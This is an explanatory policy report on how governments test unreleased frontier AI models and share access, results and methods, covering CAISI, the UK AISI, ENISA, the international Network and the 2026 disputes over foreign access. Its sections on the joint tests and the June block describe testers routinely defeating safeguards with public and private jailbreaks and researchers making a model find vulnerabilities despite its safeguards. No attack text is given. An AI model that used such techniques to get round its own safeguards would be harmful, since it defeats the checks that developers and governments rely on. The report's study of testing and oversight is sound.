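# Sharing confidential AI model access and test results between governments

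## What governments see before a model is released

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it may let a government office test it. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon, and they try to get round the company's protections. Only a few governments do this work, and the companies they depend on are mostly American. Much of what the testers learn is confidential, and it is not settled how much of it one government may share with another.

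A model is a program that a company has trained on vast amounts of data instead of writing it line by line. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay from about 2024 on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities stop. Models are therefore tested, and governments do some of the testing themselves because certain tests, especially those that touch national security, are open only to officials with authority to handle the material. Permission to test a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment access.

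### Who tests, and by what right

The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. (The administration renamed it again in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The office announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, the National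 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

None of these companies has to take part. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the federal government such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. The order's section on the framework expressly gives no authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check its terms.

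The one duty the administration has announced is that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports this, citing the news site Axios, and notes that the White House named no penalty. Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, access to the most powerful models before release for a 30-day review, which could be extended by 30 days (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill is in committee.

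Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Despite its larger budget, AISI also needs companies' agreement to test their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote on 25 September that AISI would reportedly not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI has no legal power to insist on testing them.

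The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. It can request information from developers and impose sanctions, and it has a legal right of access to models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needs developers' consent. In late May 2026 Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had restricted it to vetted organisations. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said this would require terms and conditions and a framework to guarantee secure access. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of the access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Selected partners had by then had the model for three months, according to Euronews'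 *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), so ENISA's access was not strictly pre-deployment. ENISA did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

### How much of the model the testers get

With the most limited access, testers send questions over the internet to a model running on the company's own computers. Specialists call this black-box access because testers see only the questions and answers, not the model's internal workings. The company can log every question and close the account at any time.

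A developer may go further and offer remote use of a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of the refusals and filters removed. The ordinary version of a model will refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, but that refusal does not show testers whether the model is able to explain it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with copies that have reduced or removed safeguards. A stolen login to such a copy would do far more damage than a stolen login to the public product.

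Testers may also get details of the safeguards, including what the filters look for, what triggers them, and how the company spots customers who misuse the model. These details let testers target their attacks on the safeguards instead of guessing, and a criminal could use them in the same way.

Testers may also be given the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer, retrain it to remove its refusals, and make copies that nobody can recall. Access to a model's internals is called white-box access, and *AI Safety Institutes* treats the difference between white-box and black-box access as pivotal to how good a test can be. It also matters whether testers see the model before or after the later training that teaches it how to behave.

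In practice the levels overlap. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. A computer with no internet connection cannot query a company's server, so a copy of the model presumably has to be inside the secure facility, regardless of who controls access to it.

How much a government sees depends on its level of access and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a hacking problem on its first reply in a chat window may solve it when testers connect it to a working computer, give it standard hacking software and let it try fifty times. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak test, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing what elicitation the testers used.

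### What a test produces

The shortest test result is a headline finding of a sentence or two, such as whether a model can break into a small company's network unaided. It reveals little and is the easiest result to publish. Even so, CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, and Broadband Breakfast reported that members of Congress were asking why by August 2026. A foreign government that wants to know what CAISI found now has to be told privately.

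The full report behind a headline result gives the scores on each task, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods and any holes the testers found in the safeguards. The transcripts are the complete record of what the model wrote and did. They matter more as companies turn models into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through may pass an agent that made a serious mistake on the way, which only the full set of steps would show. A partner government that doubts a headline result also needs the transcripts, which are the bulkiest and most revealing part of the record.

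Test questions differ from other results because testers bring them along and reuse them, and their value depends on secrecy. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with CAISI. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, roughly like a pupil who has seen the exam paper, so Scale had kept the data from them. Each new recipient of the questions is one more place from which they might get into a model's training data.

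Last, a test of hacking ability can reveal real vulnerabilities in software that people are using. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* explained that Mythos can both detect and exploit them, which is why Anthropic lets its partners use the model only for defence. These flaws are in someone else's product, whichever model found them. The software's maker needs to know quickly, but until a fix is released, anyone else who knows could exploit the flaw or leak it. In his June order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a clearinghouse with industry to confirm such flaws and coordinate the fixes.

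### Three things to share, and two ways to share them

Discussions of "sharing" between governments confuse three things. Sharing access lets the partner use the model. Sharing results tells the partner what somebody else's test found. Sharing methods teaches the partner how to test, including which questions, software, elicitation techniques and scoring methods to use. Early agreements between institutes covered all three, from new approaches to testing to information from companies, "including model access", according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

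Methods are usually the easiest to share, because a good way of scoring answers concerns no particular company, though some test questions, such as one about warhead design, may themselves be secret. Results are usually harder to share because they always concern some developer's product. Access is the most open-ended, because a partner with a login can look for things that the first tester never thought of. A testing body can seldom grant access by itself. CAISI uses a developer's model under an agreement, and a second government that wants the same access normally has to get it from the developer, or at least with the developer's approval.

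The choice of recipients also matters. An institute can let three named officials from one trusted partner read a report in its own building and take nothing away, or it can send the report to every member of a group such as the Network, the ten AI institutes and government offices that have worked together since 2024. If it sends the report to the whole group, ten sets of secrecy rules apply and the sender cannot know how many people will see it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* notes that a network can save companies effort by centralising the exchange of information, but also creates more points at which sensitive, proprietary material could leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on this choice, adds that sharing could damage an institute's relations with the companies. Some information also spreads within a government before it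 is shared abroad. CAISI, for example, brings in evaluators from across the American government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

### Why the supplier keeps control

Sensitive information is usually shared under originator control, which means the recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing it on. Intelligence services have long worked this way with their allies. The supplier knows best what a rival could work out from a document, and suppliers stop sharing secrets if they find them being passed on without consent. The second reason matters a lot to CAISI and AISI, which need the same few companies to give them access to the next model. A body with a legal right to the information depends less on goodwill, though the law may also require it to keep the information secret.

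Trump's order subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, recommends enforceable handling rules, tiers of access and limits on use, so that shared information reaches only the appropriate people and is used only to reduce risk.

Originator control is simple when one party supplied all the information, but test results seldom have a single originator. A report may describe a company's model, quote questions that a weapons laboratory wrote and record techniques that the testers invented. On a strict reading, all three must agree before the report is shared. The rule can also give a company a say over whether one government warns another about the company's own product.

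### One invented model, from arrival to report

Suppose that Calder, an imaginary company in California, plans to release a model named Heron in May. In March it tells CAISI about the plan and gives the testers logins to the ordinary version and a reduced-safeguard version, with a description of its filters. The weights stay on Calder's computers. Chemists at CAISI put 200 questions to Heron, some of which they wrote with government weapons experts. CAISI's engineers connect Heron to hacking tools and let it try each task many times. Heron's chemistry answers are mediocre, but its hacking ability is alarming. During testing it also finds an unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that hospitals in many countries use. CAISI writes a full report and a one-paragraph summary, and Calder tightens a filter before release.

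| What the test involved or produced | Who supplied or made it | Who would mind its leaving the United States, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's existence and release date | Calder | Calder: rivals and investors could act on the news |
| Login to the ordinary version | Calder | Calder: it wants to know who is using its model |
| Login to the reduced-safeguard version | Calder | Calder and American security officials: the user gets answers that the public version refuses |
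| Description of the filters | Calder | Calder: a reader could use it to evade them after release |
| Chemistry questions | CAISI and the weapons experts | CAISI: a leaked question stops measuring anything. The weapons experts: some questions may hint at secrets |
| Elicitation techniques | CAISI | Calder, if they also work on the public version; CAISI rather less |
| Transcripts | CAISI, using Calder's model | All of them: the transcripts hold the questions, the dangerous answers and a large sample of Heron's output |
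| Flaw in the hospital software | Heron, under CAISI's direction | The software's maker and the hospitals, until a repair is out |
| Full report | CAISI | Calder, CAISI and the weapons experts, each for its own part |
| Headline finding | CAISI | Calder, for its reputation and its sales |
| The change to the filter | Calder | Calder: the repair shows where the hole was |

Suppose CAISI wants to share what it has with AISI in London. It needs Calder's agreement to share the headline result, unless their contract already gives it. The weapons experts decide whether it can share the chemistry questions, and Calder's view hardly matters. Sharing the transcripts requires everyone's agreement. The flaw in the file-transfer program is too urgent to wait for all these agreements, because British hospitals run the same software, but it is also the item whose leak would do harm soonest. If AISI would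 rather put its own questions to Heron, CAISI can do little to help, and AISI will have to ask Calder for logins.

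## What AI institutes have shared with one another so far

Britain and the United States have left the fullest public record of sharing of any pair of governments. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI safety institutes, now called AISI and CAISI. The UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), states that the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to testing models, do research together, and carry out at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model".

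Under the note, the institutes would share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. The exception for contracts is large, because the institutes test unreleased models under agreements with the developers. The note is weaker on staff exchanges, which the institutes would only "explore". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* used more enthusiastic language, announcing "expert personnel exchanges" and the sharing of "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Neither document contains rules on who approves a transfer or how the recipient must protect what it gets.

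One early exchange involved an unreleased model. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that Anthropic worked with AISI before releasing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. At the launch, Anthropic announced that AISI had passed its results to the American institute under the memorandum. The American institute did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until August, so it received results on an American company's unreleased model from its British counterpart. Anthropic had presumably agreed to the transfer, but it did not describe what the results contained.

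In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology agreement. The passage on CAISI and AISI in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers best practices in measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and "exchanging talent between the Institutes". The governments now intended to exchange staff, but neither this document nor the two from 2024 records an actual exchange. The passage does not mention joint tests or sharing results. The agreement does not create legal obligations or change existing agreements between the two countries.

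Other pairs of governments also have arrangements, but with fewer public results. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, lists an American dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the Canadian institute signed a $1 million partnership with AISI in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This partnership need not involve access to confidential models.

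### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes soon tested two American models together before their release. These were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both institutes used each model for a limited period. Much of the testing did not require the models' weights, because it ran through software that sent the model a prompt, received its answer, and carried out the resulting command on a sealed-off virtual computer.

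US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, wrote in their technical report on the upgraded Sonnet that they worked together "to inform and improve methodology and interpretation of findings". So they shared advice on how to test and what the scores meant, but each ran its own tests. Such advice is most useful before the full run, when staff at both institutes tried their tests on a practice set, checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts.

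The institutes had to share little of their material for the hacking tests. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American institute used 40 publicly available challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best older model tested for comparison. AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 privately developed. The model solved 36% of the challenges at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. It is unclear from the institutes' description of their joint work whether the American testers ever saw the 32 private challenges.

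The institutes tested the safeguards in similar ways. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. AISI used both public and privately developed jailbreaks, and it too could routinely get round the safeguards. In their joint report, the institutes therefore told Anthropic and the public that the safeguards were weak, but a description of AISI's private attacks would have been much more useful to a criminal than that finding.

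Only the American institute published its biology results. It tested the model on a set of multiple-choice research questions, where the model mostly scored significantly below human experts but sometimes beat them when given bioinformatics tools. AISI also ran biology tests but wrote that it was not publishing its findings "at this time". The two institutes help each other interpret findings, so they have probably discussed those on biology, but neither the overview nor the introduction to the technical report confirms that AISI gave the American institute its results.

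They repeated the pattern with o1, but reported on three domains instead of four, leaving out safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. The best comparison model solved 35%. AISI again withheld its findings on biology.

The o1 test also shows how widely one government can share material, since four agencies besides the institute helped evaluate the model before its release. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at the hacking tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. According to the full report on o1 (US AISI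 and UK AISI, 2024), the version they worked with lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before release, but published their report on Sonnet four weeks after its launch and their report on o1 thirteen days after. The developers published less. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the joint test took place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' evaluations but says they are "not included in this report". A third government that wanted the results before release would have had to get them from the developer or from one of the two institutes.

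NIST's overview gives o1 a score of 36% on AISI's apprentice-level challenges, well behind the best comparison model at 46%. The full report gives 46% for both, so one of the two figures for o1 must be wrong. A partner government would have needed both documents to notice the discrepancy.

### The Network and its exercises

The Network includes many more governments but has much less confidential material to work with. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a statement that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS, that statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms and suggested only that cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information and developing tests together.

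The members launched the Network in San Francisco that November with a joint mission statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a fact sheet. In the statement, they foresaw sharing test results "as appropriate". That wording lets each member decide what to share, so a member can share nothing without breaking its commitment. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had already urged members to identify the kinds of information they should share and to develop mechanisms for sharing them. It also proposed tiers of membership, with full decision-making powers for countries that already had an institute and access to selected resources for newcomers.

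The Network's first exercise involved the most open exchange described here. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Meta had already made the model's weights public. The model answered grade-school maths problems, reading comprehension questions, and a test covering fourteen languages. Technical staff from the three institutes met every week. When their maths scores did not match, they shared their code and output logs, went through the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their programs read the model's answers and limited their length.

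A government would need this kind of sharing to check a partner's work on a new model. It was easy here because Meta had released the weights, so the institutes needed no developer's consent to exchange transcripts, and all three sets of questions were public. The participants acknowledged that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together. The exercise showed that three institutes can open their records to one another, but not whether they would do so with a model under contract.

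A larger exercise then tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The department does not list the United States. Its summary also does not name the models, so it gives no evidence that any of them was unreleased.

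The Australian department drew on researchers from the national science agency, a university and several private organisations. That is a sensible way for a country with a small institute to contribute, and it does no harm when the material is public. But if the exercise had used an unreleased model, the developer would have had to trust Australia's officials and outside experts, and those of the other participants.

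Members can also contribute language expertise that the Americans lack. In the pilot, the American institute ran the fourteen-language test, and Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Kenya can contribute to that even if it never gets access to an unreleased model.

### Guidance on methods

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and gave the Network its present name, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", a change that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states American aims more bluntly, describing CAISI's participation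 as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

The Network's members published their first points of agreement in February 2026, fifteen months after its launch. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that testers should set a clear objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check their results for faults (by reading transcripts, for instance), and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They left five questions open, including what information evaluators should share and what they should hold back, since a full account of a method can help someone else reproduce a dangerous ability.

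In July 2026, when its members met in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. The document recommends that testers use a handful of questions for first experiments, about 70 to 80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, without looking at the last group while tuning. It also recommends that they keep complete logs and record which safeguards were switched on. For log analysis, it refers readers to a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, so the two institutes have continued to work together on methods.

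The document covers only existing automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests by specialists, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and most issues specific to agents, which the members intend to cover next. This is a reasonable choice for a first guide, because new testers will probably start with automated tests. But the omitted subjects include those that produce the most sensitive results. The document advises keeping some test questions private, but it gives no procedure for members to share confidential results with one another.

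The closest thing to such a procedure is a proposal from one member, Canada. With the Seoul meeting, the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each published an essay on one of the open questions. The Canadian essay, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues for openness by default but lists three things to withhold from the public: dangerous test material, insights from attacks on safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

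The Canadian institute's essay suggests sharing different amounts of detail with different audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses to fix. Trusted bodies such as governments could get more sensitive information "under appropriate controls". For example, a tester could securely send results that document a successful jailbreak to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members. Datasets on weapons or cyberattacks could go to vetted recipients with a need to know. Everyone else would learn how the testers built the dataset and perhaps see a few invented examples.

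The Canadian institute's outline is workable but leaves the difficult parts to others. It does not specify the controls, and it treats the Network's members as one trusted group although their secrecy rules differ. It also does not address cases where a developer's contract forbids sharing what a careful tester would like to send. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the coordinator's account of the Seoul meeting, summarises the essay as "a case for maximum transparency" and does not present its proposals as rules of the Network.

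### What has crossed a border

The table covers only the documents discussed above, which run from April 2024 to July 2026, so it leaves out the 2026 disputes over foreign access to American models. "Silent" means that published accounts don't show whether the American and British institutes exchanged the material, though they may well have. The "Only published" column lists what other governments could learn only from public documents.

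| Kind of information | Shared in the Network | Shared between the US and the UK | Only published | No evidence of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on how to test | Yes, in meetings, exercises and the 2026 guidance | Yes, in both joint tests and a later joint paper | – | – |
| Code, output logs and transcripts | Yes, for Llama 3.1 405B, a public model | Silent for the upgraded Sonnet and o1 | – | In the Network, for any unreleased model |
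| Results on unreleased models | – | Yes: AISI's results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute also helped to interpret findings in the joint tests | The joint reports, which the other eight members could read after release | In the Network, before release |
| AISI's biology findings | – | Silent | – | In the Network |
| Private test questions and jailbreaks | – | Silent | – | In the Network |
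| Access to an unreleased model | – | Both institutes had access to the upgraded Sonnet and o1. Silent on whether one ever obtained it for the other | – | In the Network |
| Model weights | Not needed: Meta had published Llama's | – | – | For any unreleased model |
| A developer's description of its filters | – | Silent | – | In the Network |
| Unrepaired flaws in other companies' software | – | – | – | Anywhere in these documents |
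| Staff | – | Planned in 2024 and 2025. Silent on whether anyone moved | – | In the Network |

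## The 2026 disputes over foreign access to American models

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested the same unreleased models side by side. In 2026 disputes arose over foreign access to such models, first between the EU and one American developer, and then between the American government and its allies. Much of what is known about them comes from unnamed officials, so it matters who has confirmed each event.

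### April and May: Britain tests Mythos while the EU negotiates

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of its model for finding software flaws. It gave the model to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), a Slovak news report. In an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the UK government wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Ministers also cited AISI's estimate that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

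No EU body had access to the model. The European Commission spent several weeks in talks with Anthropic, and its officials met the company in San Francisco in the last week of May. On 1 June Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, confirmed that they had held several productive meetings and that Anthropic had made ENISA an offer. He welcomed the prospect of future access, so ENISA did not yet have it.

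Some news outlets nevertheless reported the offer as if access had already been given. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* ("Anthropic gave the EU access to the AI model Mythos") quotes the same cautious statement from Regnier. It also notes that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos. The EU had its own secrets to protect, because an agency that uses a developer's model on its own networks may show the developer where those networks are weak.

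On 25 June, PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg story, stated that Anthropic had given ENISA access at the start of June. Bloomberg's story of 10 September, carried by Business Standard, does not support this, since it puts the start of access more than three months after Anthropic first signalled it. Most likely, Anthropic offered access in late May, the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, and ENISA could not use the model until about September. ENISA might have had a short trial of Mythos Preview in early June, but no official has mentioned one.

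### June: the American block

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both before release. One peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the guardrails and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister repeated that AISI had done the tests, but did not confirm or deny the claim about its findings.

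By then nobody could use either model. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic had received a directive from the American government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government used its export control powers, although it is disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

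The block was a response to a discovery by Amazon researchers, not to anything foreign governments had done. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials. Anthropic responded that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it later added a filter that it claimed blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

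A ban on all foreign nationals also covers the staff of foreign testing bodies, and Anthropic did not describe an exception for them. The British minister told the Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and would not comment on American export decisions. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, told Bloomberg that she had raised the ban with the Trump administration herself, according to PYMNTS.

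The United States first eased its restrictions on 26 June, for American organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quoted a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list of more than 100 names, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters story. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a tester at AISI could not unless AISI was on the list, which Anthropic described as a set of US organisations. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington.

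On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners and gave their details to the authorities. No outlet reported a formal order like the one Anthropic had received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed on X, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos 5 for the approved American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including international ones.

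In the same post, Anthropic promised to give the American government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It did not promise either to share those models with other governments or to withhold them.

### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead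 of its release only the week before.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then addressed the matter in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, though he did not mention Mythos. In the letter, which Kelly quoted, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

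De Zoete's letter is the best evidence on Mythos 5.1, because a named official wrote it to Parliament. It establishes that AISI did not have the model. According to Mint, Anthropic described the model as available only to a set of American organisations. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's description included a reason, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

The EU made some progress in the same weeks, as ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5, though not Mythos 5.1. Regnier announced the tests on 10 September and said that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). In early September, OpenAI was letting both AISI and ENISA use its most powerful model, while Anthropic was keeping its newest one within the United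 States.

Two weeks later, on 24 September, the news site Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico cited unnamed sources. One of them, a senior American official, said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", and that officials wanted American systems secure first.

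The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. In a statement about working closely with the United States, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. Confirmation by an official from a second government makes the report more credible, but the request remains unpublished and no company has acknowledged it.

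The official's claim of a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release only weeks earlier. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy. Both accounts could be true if the US government had always wanted to test models first and had finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time. In that case, the request would have delayed AISI's testing, and the effect of the delay would have depended on whether the American review ended before the launch.

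Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including foreign companies, although the reported White House request concerned only AISI. Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". That may be right, but Anthropic may instead have had its own reasons or acted on its talks with the government about foreign partners, which had been going on since June.

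### October to December: access resumes

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give models to AISI before release (Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

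Narayan's speech did not fully confirm the Telegraph's report, though it is often taken to have done so. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never acknowledged a wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working with the American government "to retain" access. He did not list all the models AISI was testing. The only one he named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, whereas the request Politico had reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his speech did not establish that AISI had Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1.

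Narayan was also cautious about how long the access would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking, while the Telegraph credited his own lobbying. Nobody has published an agreement, if a written one exists.

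Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter, since the dates of the request and its withdrawal are not public.

The strongest evidence of working access came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called "Zero Energy". AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the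 models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

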